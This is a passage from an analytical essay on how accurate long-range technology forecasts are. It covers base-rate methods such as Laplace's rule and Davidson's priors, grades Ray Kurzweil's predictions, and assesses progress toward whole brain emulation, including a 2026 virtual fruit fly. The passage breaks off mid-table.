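Vague wording gives judges more room to interpret a forecast. The RAND panel predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka, which dates from 1942, already fit that description, so the analysts assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. Kott and Perconti removed the vaguest statements, which made judging easier but left a more precise set than the original. They also deleted caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available", which probably counted against the forecasters.

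The choice of items may matter most. Kahn and Wiener admitted that they included the last fifty of their hundred partly to show how easy it was to produce such a list. Several of the military forecasts were small extensions of existing equipment, such as a laser-guided tank munition, and a few predicted that something would *not* exist. One source expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles by 2020, while two others expected aircraft to shoot each other down with lasers. Including both forecasts guaranteed at least one error, but a forecaster can easily get many forecasts right by predicting that difficult things won't happen.

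An earlier study by the same company shows how much the success rate can depend on which documents are selected. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) used the same 30 percent rule, and Kott and Perconti report that only 14 percent of its technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Mullins, using other documents, got 37 percent for long-range technology forecasts. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and numerical methods at predicting when. This is a further reason to give the RAND panellists' answers of "never" more weight than their dates.

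### Forecasts that were too slow

All these studies start from predictions, so they can't count the inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most profound limitation of their work. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but cites wireless telephones and computers as successes that surprised even some of their inventors and promoters.

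Recent forecasts about AI have mostly erred in this direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, were among those who underestimated progress most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. AI researchers did better overall, but not on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

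Todd's forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94 percent by September. One reason was that Todd was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and so often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

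Leaders of AI companies, however, slightly overestimated the pace of AI progress, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or GDP so soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared reality with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that they had helped to write. They found measured progress running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75 percent.

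These results are good evidence against a blanket rule of cutting every bold forecast in half. They are weaker evidence about merging with machines, because Todd's cases mostly concern how quickly a number would rise when researchers were already measuring it and companies were spending heavily to raise it. An AI that solves mathematical problems might help build a brain scanner, but a forecaster would have to argue for that separately.

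Mullins reports that long-term forecasts are as likely to put an event too early as too late. But analysts can measure an error in years only if the event has happened. The comparison therefore leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, such as the prediction of human hibernation by 2000, which still hasn't happened.

### A probability for something that has never happened

In 1964, the RAND panels tried to predict when people would extend human intelligence by linking a brain directly to a computer. Nobody has done it in the 62 years since. Dividing successes by years gives a base rate of zero, but the same calculation gives zero for every invention before somebody builds it.

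The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the classic way around this, the rule of succession. Suppose that success has the same chance q, called the hazard rate, in every year in which it has not yet happened. We don't know q, so before looking at the record we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

For a given q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of q gives 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years all fail, given that the first n did:

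P(no success in the next m years) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

P(success within the next m years) = m / (n + m + 1).

With n = 62 and m = 50, the chance of success is 50/113, or 44 percent.

This is a remarkably high number for a record with no successes. The problem is clearer if the rule is applied at the start of 1964, when n was 0. It then gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 98 percent chance within 62 years, which no sensible person believed at the time. The rule gives such high numbers because it starts by treating a yearly chance of 90 percent as just as plausible as one of 1 percent.

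Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaces that starting assumption. Davidson wanted to estimate the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, from little more than how long people had been trying to build it. The forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, 1/k. After n years without success, the chance in the next year is 1/(n + k). Laplace's rule is the case where k = 2.

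To get the chance of m more failures, multiply the chances of failing in each year:

(n + k − 1)/(n + k) × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) × … × (n + m + k − 2)/(n + m + k − 1).

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves (n + k − 1)/(n + m + k − 1). Therefore

P(success within the next m years) = m / (n + m + k − 1).

If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, the chance of success in the next 50 years is 50/411, or about 12 percent. In 1964 the same assumption would have given about a 17 percent chance of success over the following 62 years, so the lack of success is not very surprising.

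### Choosing the start date and the first-year chance

The table shows the chance of success in the 50 years after 2026 for three start dates and four first-year chances.

| Counting from | 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1929 (Bernal's book) | 34% | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 1964 (the RAND survey) | 44% | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| 2016 (the founding of Neuralink) | 82% | 31% | 14% | 5% |

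Under Laplace's rule, the choice of start date can more than double the estimate, and no date is obviously correct. Bernal had an idea but no means of pursuing it, the RAND panellists were only answering a questionnaire, and researchers were working on brain implants long before Neuralink existed. If the first-year chance is set at 1 in 300, the start date hardly matters, because a few decades of failure barely lower an estimate that was already low. But the estimate then depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which can't be derived from the record of failures.

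Both methods also treat every year as an equal attempt, although a field with thousands of researchers gets more done in a year than a field with ten. Davidson tries counting researcher-years, or the computing power used to develop AI, instead of calendar years. Suppose the next 50 years bring as much research on brain-computer links as 200 average years since 1964. With the first-year chance still at 1 in 300, the probability rises from 12 percent to 200/561, or about 36 percent. If funding stopped, the probability would fall below 12 percent.

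The usual way to choose the first-year chance is to look at similar technologies, such as those on the scored lists. About 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's hundred items succeeded within 33 years. A first-year chance of roughly 1 in 41 would produce that rate and gives the brain-computer link a 33 percent chance in the next 50 years. Their computing items succeeded at a rate of 80 percent, which corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1 in 9 and gives the link a 42 percent chance in the next 50 years. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 puts the link in a class of inventions of which only about 10 percent arrive within 33 years.

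Any technology belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate, and no neutral rule picks one. This is called the reference-class problem. An implant that extends intelligence could be classed as a medical device, a computing project, an item from a list of long shots or an old human dream. The hundred items are a poor match, because Kahn and Wiener chose them as almost certain and put this invention on a different list. A class of old dreams is biased toward failures, because we tend to stop calling something a dream once it exists, as happened with flying. A class with a much lower success rate than the hundred seems somewhat preferable, but "much lower" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

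Davidson had the same difficulty with AGI. The central estimate was about an 8 percent chance by 2036, but other plausible choices gave anything from 1 to 18 percent. The method is meant to give forecasters a starting estimate to revise. For AGI, the measured progress that Todd describes is a reason to revise that estimate sharply upwards. There is much less evidence of that kind for an implant that extends intelligence, so the final forecast depends more on the starting estimate.

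### Adding the chance of "never"

Both formulas assume that the yearly chance of success is never zero, and the probability approaches 1 as m grows, so success must come if people keep trying for long enough. Neither formula allows for the answer "never", which some panellists gave, though Davidson considers an extension that gives some probability to AGI being impossible.

Suppose that in 1964 you gave the brain-computer link a 60 percent chance of ever arriving, and used the formulas only for the timing. Of 1,000 possible histories, 400 never contain the link. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, about 497 of the other 600 would still not have it today. The link would eventually arrive in 497 of the 897 histories that don't yet have it, so the chance that it ever arrives is now 55 percent. The chance that it arrives in the next 50 years falls from 12 to about 7 percent.

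Under Laplace's rule, fewer than 10 of the 600 would still be without success after 62 years. The chance that the link ever comes drops to about 2 percent, and the chance that it comes in the next 50 years drops from 44 percent to 1 percent. Laplace's rule gives the much higher forecast if success is certain to come eventually, but the much lower one if it may never come, because the earlier success was expected, the more strongly 62 years of failure suggest that it never will.

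## Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a merger by 2045

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with AI by about 2045. He bases the date on measured trends in computing rather than on how often similar inventions have succeeded. He has used the same method for hundreds of other dated predictions, and enough of those dates have passed to check how well the method works.

### From cheaper computing to a larger mind

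Kurzweil's argument begins with the exponential growth in computing per dollar, which he traces in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) back to the machines that processed the 1890 US census. Each kind of hardware eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, and this pushes engineers to develop the next kind. Moore's law, by which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth kind. Kurzweil calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns and describes the growth as doubly exponential, meaning that the doubling time also shortens.

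From this he concludes that AI will match human intelligence by 2029, a date based on a forecast about hardware. Orf (2026) writes in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years") that Kurzweil reasoned in 1999 that AGI would come with machines capable of a trillion operations per second. That number is probably a mistake, because in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach a trillion by 2009 and put the capacity of a human brain 20,000 times higher.

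*The Singularity Is Nearer*, expanding.mind's outline of Kurzweil's book of that name, describes the next step, in which nanobots (microscopic robots) would connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. People would have virtual neurons in addition to the ones in their skulls. Kurzweil calls the resulting merger the singularity. He expects it to increase human intelligence up to a millionfold, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

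| Step | What a trend can tell us | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing keeps getting cheaper | Calculations per second per dollar, over more than a century | Whether the trend will last |
| Human-level AI by 2029 | When enough hardware will be affordable | Whether enough hardware leads to intelligence |
| Nanobots link the neocortex to the cloud | Almost nothing | Whether anyone can build them, and how |
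| A merger by 2045 multiplies intelligence | How much outside computing people could afford | Whether a brain could use it as part of its own thinking |

### Where extrapolation stops working

The outline gives a doubling time of about 16 months for computing per dollar. At that rate, the same money would buy nearly 20,000 times as much computing in late 2045 as it does now. If the doubling time were two years, it would buy only about 700 times as much. So a modest error in the rate becomes a large error in the result after 19 years. Both figures are for computers outside the head and don't depend on whether anyone builds nanobots.

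Kurzweil limits his law to information technologies. When some critics object that men's razors went from one blade to two to four but not to eight, he answers that razors aren't one yet. But it is hard to see why a nanobot in the cortex should count as an information technology. It would contain a computer, but it would also have to reach the right place, do no damage, and exchange signals with living cells for years.

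Kurzweil answers that medicine has become an information technology. He writes that the cost of reading a unit of DNA had been halving every year and the resolution of brain scans doubling. These measurements are real, but they don't track progress in implanting devices in the cortex.

Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing show how the method can go wrong when he applies it to the body. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. From then on, people's remaining life expectancy would grow faster than they used it up. The actual rise was then about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it wasn't speeding up. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reports that he now thinks ageing could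 stop being a one-way process within about a decade, so his goal is still about as far off as he put it in 2001.

Even in computing, specialists can foresee a change that a smooth curve hides. When Kurzweil was writing about doubly exponential growth around 2000, chip engineers generally thought that the recent burst of extra speed was temporary. Undergraduate courses taught that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in performance. A forecaster can also misjudge the consequences of a correctly predicted trend. Another futurist correctly predicted in 1998 that telephone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that people would have a huge number of lines at home by 2005.

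### The predictions for 2009

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In October 2010 Kurzweil graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated another 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups together give the 86 percent success rate that his admirers often quote.

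For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers rate 172 predictions from the same book as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Among the ratings from nine volunteers whom Armstrong recruited directly, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. In a second group, who came through a volunteering site called Youtopia, the figures were 30 percent and 57 percent.

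Kurzweil had already complained that his critics picked out his failures. One of them listed five false predictions and three accurate ones, and ignored the rest. His complaint is fair against a short list of mistakes, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong, whose volunteers worked from the whole set of predictions.

Most of the disagreement is about how to read the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as true because people carry phones in their pockets and pin music players to their shirts. He also counts his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as true, since he never wrote that they would be common. He did write that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he defends that prediction too. The journalist John Rennie replies in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*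 (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that such chips were still a niche product.

Rennie's more general complaint is that interpreting Kurzweil's predictions loosely enough to make them true can also make them trivial. His example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, the prediction is false. If it means only that phones and other small devices would do much of what computers do, it was close to true when he made it, because smartphones were already on sale.

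Some of Kurzweil's predictions did come true. He predicted in his first book that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In the same book, he predicted portable computers connected to worldwide information networks, though Rennie points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals of this kind in 1987.

### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 assessors, 24 of whom rated every statement. According to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), assessors were to judge only whether a prediction was accurate, however obvious it was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. They were also to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which soon made two of the false predictions true: that most meetings and most teaching would be remote.

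Slashdot gives the shares of all the ratings:

| Rating | Share |
| --- | --- |
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

(The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) The assessors gave a favourable rating about a quarter of the time, compared with 42 percent from Armstrong's own volunteers for the 2009 predictions. The predictions made 20 years ahead did much worse than those made ten years ahead.

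These percentages are shares of ratings, not of predictions. If we average the ratings for each prediction and round to the nearest grade, only three of the 105 predictions come out as true and 32 as plainly false. That is 3 percent and 30 percent, compared with 12 percent and 52 percent of the ratings. Both shares fall because averaging moves every disputed prediction towards the middle of the scale. The lower share of true predictions therefore doesn't prove, as one critic claims, that the 12 percent is far too generous.

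The assessors were volunteers from an online community with its own views about technology, and they often disagreed. The typical spread (standard deviation) of their ratings for a single prediction was about 1 on the five-point scale, where the largest possible is 2. A different group might have moved the shares by several percentage points, but only a very different group could have brought them to 86 percent.

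### What counts as one prediction

Early in 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his book. By October he counted 147, and Armstrong's volunteers graded 172. The three totals come from dividing the same text in different ways, and the division affects the score.

Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the book-sized computers came true. A grader who splits this into four predictions gives it one success out of four. A grader who treats it as one prediction and reads it literally gives it zero out of one, and a lenient grader might call it weakly true.

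Splitting a prediction can also turn a failure into half a success. The book predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads will still be mostly conventional. One of the 2009 assessors marked the first half false and the second half true. Scored separately from the claim it qualifies, the second half was easy to get right, because it only required most local roads to stay as they were.

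Separate predictions also don't always provide separate evidence. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that one could predict computer performance for each of a thousand consecutive minutes. All thousand predictions would probably succeed or fail together, so a perfect score would be little more evidence than a single correct guess.

The lowest score came from a grader who used a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which one of his business partners had cited in support of the 86 percent figure. The grader read each prediction literally and passed it only if every part was true. Four of the 59 predictions that could be judged passed, or 7 percent. Including a few arguable ones raises this to seven of 62, or 11 percent.

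A study of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein was much more favorable. It covered predictions for at least 30 years ahead, taken from about a third of their non-fiction. Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 percent of the time, a record the study's sponsor called "fine". One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel. Asimov predicted in 1964 that people would use their phone screens to read documents and look at photographs.

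The scores for the three writers leave out near misses, whereas the strict grader counted Kurzweil's near misses as failures. The study also accepted some statements that something "may well" happen, which could not be proved false. After a reader objected to Heinlein getting credit for predicting a continent-wide electronic brain that controls all aircraft, the researchers downgraded that prediction to ambiguous. Even so, the strict grader thought the three writers would score well above Kurzweil if graded the same way.

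### Whether brains and bodies did worse than computers

The merger needs new technology inside the body, so it would help to know whether Kurzweil's predictions about such technology were less accurate than his predictions about computers. One commenter on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had predicted software much better.

The individual items mostly support this. Speech recognition, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks all arrived, though late. But carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon as the main material for computing, and spinning hard drives did not disappear. The five predictions that every assessor marked false all concerned virtual reality and lifelike communication at a distance, including a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

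Kurzweil's predictions about the body have an equally mixed record. He was right that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, would be widely used in 2019, but their use had been growing slowly and steadily since before he wrote. Robotic legs that allow paraplegic people to walk, which he expected in the early 2000s, were still not in general use in 2022. His book makes two different predictions about cancer. The main text suggests only that certain new drugs would help, but in an imaginary conversation later in the book, a woman from the future says that they have eliminated most forms of the disease as a major killer.

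Kurzweil's predictions did better when they extended something that already existed, whether in a computer or in an ear, and worse when they needed a new kind of device. His record therefore lacks the clean division between computing and biology that Albright found in Kahn and Wiener's list. A nanobot that connects the cortex to the cloud is clearly a new kind of device.

That makes even the 7 percent a poor guide to whether the merger will happen, because most of the correct predictions behind it were safe ones, such as that there would be no global economic collapse. A forecaster who gets seven of 40 safe predictions right and none of 22 bold ones also scores 11 percent, and that score gives us no reason to believe the next bold one.

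### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right but early. Many of his software predictions for 2009 came true during the following decade, and most of his predictions would stay true once they came true. His score should therefore keep rising as long as people grade the same list.

The right correction to Kurzweil's dates depends on the kind of error he makes. In 2005, he predicted a merger for 2045. If he is always ten years early, it should come in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the 40 years become 80, and it should come in 2085. Both corrections assume that the merger will happen and, like Mullins's errors in years, are based only on inventions that eventually arrived.

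Kurzweil's forecast for AI has done far better than his critics expected. He bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI would be able to pass as human by 2029. Rennie reports that in 2010 neuroscientists and AI researchers thought this timetable highly unrealistic. AI has since advanced faster than most of the recent forecasts Todd scored, and 2029 now looks like a very good guess to have made in 1999. Because this prediction was bold and experts rejected it, it deserves more credit than a dozen predictions about smaller computers.

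Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain first and then build AI from what they learned. Instead, developers trained artificial neural networks, which were inspired by the brain, on data without working out how the brain works. Progress in AI has therefore produced little of the knowledge needed for a link to the cortex.

Suppose you gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2029, and gave the merger a 4 percent chance of happening by 2045 if that AI arrived on time and no chance otherwise. Your forecast for the merger was then 2 percent. If the AI arrives on time, the forecast rises to 4 percent. Further success in AI can't raise it unless you also become more confident about the brain link. You might if you think AI will speed up neuroscience, but that is a separate argument with its own evidence.

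We can't estimate the probability of the brain link from a trend, so we have to go back to base rates. If we start counting in 1964 and assume a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, an implant that extends intelligence has about a 5 percent chance of arriving in the next 19 years. Kurzweil's merger should be much less likely, because it would also require the implant to work without ordinary surgery and make people up to a million times more intelligent.

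### Kurzweil's position in 2026

itmania.hu reports that Kurzweil still holds to both dates, 2029 for AI and 2045 for the merger. In September he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to reach the brain with nanoparticles taken through the nose and has so far experimented on mice. At the announcement he said that the aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, as Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports. Kurzweil thinks that having to use a separate device slows down our access to AI.

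In November he told Fortune that humans expand themselves when, for example, they put language and purpose inside a machine, which he said has "already been done". If using a machine that thinks is enough to expand a person, anyone who uses a chatbot has begun to merge, and Kurzweil could count his 2045 prediction as correct without any nanobots. A version that other people could score would require a device inside the brains of healthy people, and a large gain on tests of memory or reasoning that disappears when the device is switched off.

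## Whole brain emulation: a forecast that needs several things to be true

Laboratories can already do many of the steps in whole brain emulation on small animals or small pieces of tissue, and emulation doesn't need nanobots, as Kurzweil's merger does. Emulating a person requires every step to work on the same human brain, so the probability of emulation depends on how the chances of the separate steps combine.

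### From a preserved brain to a running model

Technicians treat the brain with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and image every section with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less, so the experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted for their 2008 roadmap thought a scan should resolve about 5 nanometres within each section and 50 from one section to the next.

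Software then lines up the images, follows each neuron from section to section and marks the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another. The result is a connectome, or wiring map. The software sometimes mistakenly traces one neuron as two, or two as one, so people have to check the map.

A wiring map shows that two neurons connect, but not what the connection does. To build a working model, researchers also need to know whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other, how strongly, and how the connection changes with use. Much of this depends on molecules that electron microscopes barely show. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several ways to get this information. Researchers can record from living neurons, or stimulate some and watch how others respond. They can also use expansion microscopy, which involves swelling the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under an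 ordinary light microscope and marking particular proteins with fluorescent labels.

A computer then runs the model together with a simulated body and surroundings, so that the emulated brain has things to sense and move. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the body and surroundings to need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

The last step is to test the model against the animal's behaviour and against brain activity that was not used to build it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. This test is demanding because a model of a typical snail would fail it.

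### How much detail a model needs

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole regions of the brain down to quantum effects. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants thought that an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The table shows some of the levels, with the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time and the roadmap's estimate of the earliest year that power would be available.

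| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computers costing $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
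| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

A model at level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as one at level 4, so the workshop's consensus covered a very wide range. The supercomputer dates have held up fairly well so far. The first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second did so in 2022, three years after the estimate for level 4. (The roadmap gives a price of $1 million for the supercomputer dates too. But they start from a 2008 machine that cost about $100 million, so the price looks like a mistake.)

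All of this assumes there is some level below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A programmer can reproduce an old computer's behaviour without simulating the electric currents in its chips, because the logic doesn't depend on the exact currents. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, because small swirls keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent water in this respect.

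A less detailed emulation needs less computing power but more understanding of the brain. The physics at level 10 is well understood, but the computation is enormous. Working at level 4 makes the computation manageable, but researchers must already know which features of a neuron they can safely leave out.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, later said in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the document was not really a roadmap. He objected that it deals almost entirely with collecting structural data, and not with how to work out what the parts of an unknown system do. That is slightly harsh, since the roadmap includes "deducing function" as a milestone. But it gives year-by-year estimates for computing and nothing comparable for that milestone, which has turned out to be much harder.

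### Maps have improved faster than models

The first complete wiring map, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost per neuron has fallen to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each a human map would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

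*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis, describes one of the largest maps of human brain tissue, which covers one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of a brain. Experts spent over three and a half hours per neuron correcting the mapping software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million people working for a year. Software would have to do nearly all of this checking, which seems quite likely given how fast AI is improving. Researchers have also mapped a similar-sized piece of mouse cortex, but not a whole mouse brain.

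The complete maps cover much smaller brains. Researchers published a map of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and a map of the 139,255 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, about 460 times as many neurons 38 years later. A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. If the largest complete map kept growing at the same exponential rate, it would reach human size in about 2107. Two data points are too few to establish a reliable trend, though, and the falling cost suggests that progress is now faster than the 38-year average.

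Working out what neurons do has gone more slowly. Researchers can now record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, but they very rarely have recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. Even with both, several models may fit the same recordings, so Zanichelli and colleagues want more experiments that disturb particular neurons. The sceptics' best example is that researchers have had the worm's wiring since 1986 but still have no convincing digital worm, as Schons, who also worked on the 2025 report, points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

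The failure to emulate 302 neurons in forty years is strong evidence that a map is not enough, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because very few people have worked on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly pursuing brain emulation. As with Davidson's method for AGI, a forecaster who counts researcher-years instead of calendar years will draw a less pessimistic conclusion from the same record.

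Sceptics also cite the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. One expert surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists it among past projects that "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals". But its simulations filled in typical patterns of connection for each layer of the cortex instead of copying the wiring of a real brain, so they did not test the method described here.

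### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. A display beside the fly showed activity in a model of a fly's brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. The brain model includes all of the roughly 139,000 mapped neurons and about 50 million connections, but each simulated neuron only adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The brain model is close to level 4 in Sandberg and Bostrom's list.

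The two models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. When virtual dust lands on the fly's antennae, for example, the program activates the neurons that sense touch there. The activity spreads through the wiring and reaches neurons known to trigger grooming. The program reads the activity of these neurons and makes the virtual body groom.

A real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon's model reads only a few of them. Eon also chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The model leaves out learning almost entirely, along with hunger and hormones. Eon also says that the visual activity in the video has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

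*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model contributes little to what viewers see. Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, whose about 15,000 neurons turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated steps. The video would look much the same if the entire brain model were replaced by a few lines of code that made the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

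Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed criteria for success. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, concedes in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

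That article is mainly about an experiment that supports the critics' point more strongly. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body. They sent signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, pairing them at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs, which worms don't have. The combination walked very much like a real fly.

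The experiment shows that if a trained network sits between the brain and the body, lifelike movement is almost no evidence that the brain model is faithful. It doesn't directly test Eon's fly, because Eon set many of the fly's links by hand. An obvious test would be to scramble the fly's wiring and see whether its behaviour gets worse. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to know whether its model is more accurate than a random network.

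Two other results are better evidence that wiring matters. Before Eon gave it a body, the same brain model had correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches. In an earlier simulation of more than 20,000 fly neurons, activity was more stable and more varied with realistic wiring than with random wiring.

Modellers may soon be able to do without some of the trained controllers. Brunton and colleagues cite two nearly complete maps of the brain and nerve cord, one of them from a male fly. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that a map of a fly's entire nervous system appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. Such a map supplies the missing circuits, but researchers still have to find out how the neurons in them behave.

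### Whether simple neurons are enough

Eon's approach makes sense if simplified neurons capture most of what matters. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that they might, because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and brains evolved under noisier conditions than computers operate in. The commenter also thinks single neurons matter less in larger brains, so a rough copy of a human might be relatively better than a rough copy of a worm.

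Another commenter replies that systematic errors, unlike random ones, don't tend to cancel out. A tiny dose of LSD, for example, alters one kind of signalling throughout the brain and changes how the whole brain behaves. An emulation that left out an important signalling molecule could fail in a similar way, even if it tolerated any amount of random noise.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that each commenter is right about a different timescale. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so moment-to-moment brain activity seems robust. Learning is more delicate, since lack of sleep and many common drugs disrupt it. An emulation with simple neurons might therefore behave plausibly for a few minutes but never form a new memory. Whether that counts as emulating a person depends on the resolution criteria.

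The same problem affects the best-known forecast about insects. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, argued that emulating an insect's brain was realistically achievable by 2038. If Eon's fly counts as an emulation, this came true 12 years early. But Collins asked for realistic models of how signals travel through the branches of each neuron, which Eon's model lacks. By that standard, the wiring map is ready well ahead of the deadline, but the rest of the forecast has yet to be met.

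### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose you want the probability that someone will emulate a particular person's brain by 2100. You could require four conditions to hold by then, with these invented probabilities:

| Condition | Chance considered alone | Chance if all the conditions above it hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fairly simple model of neurons and synapses is enough | 0.6 | 0.6 |
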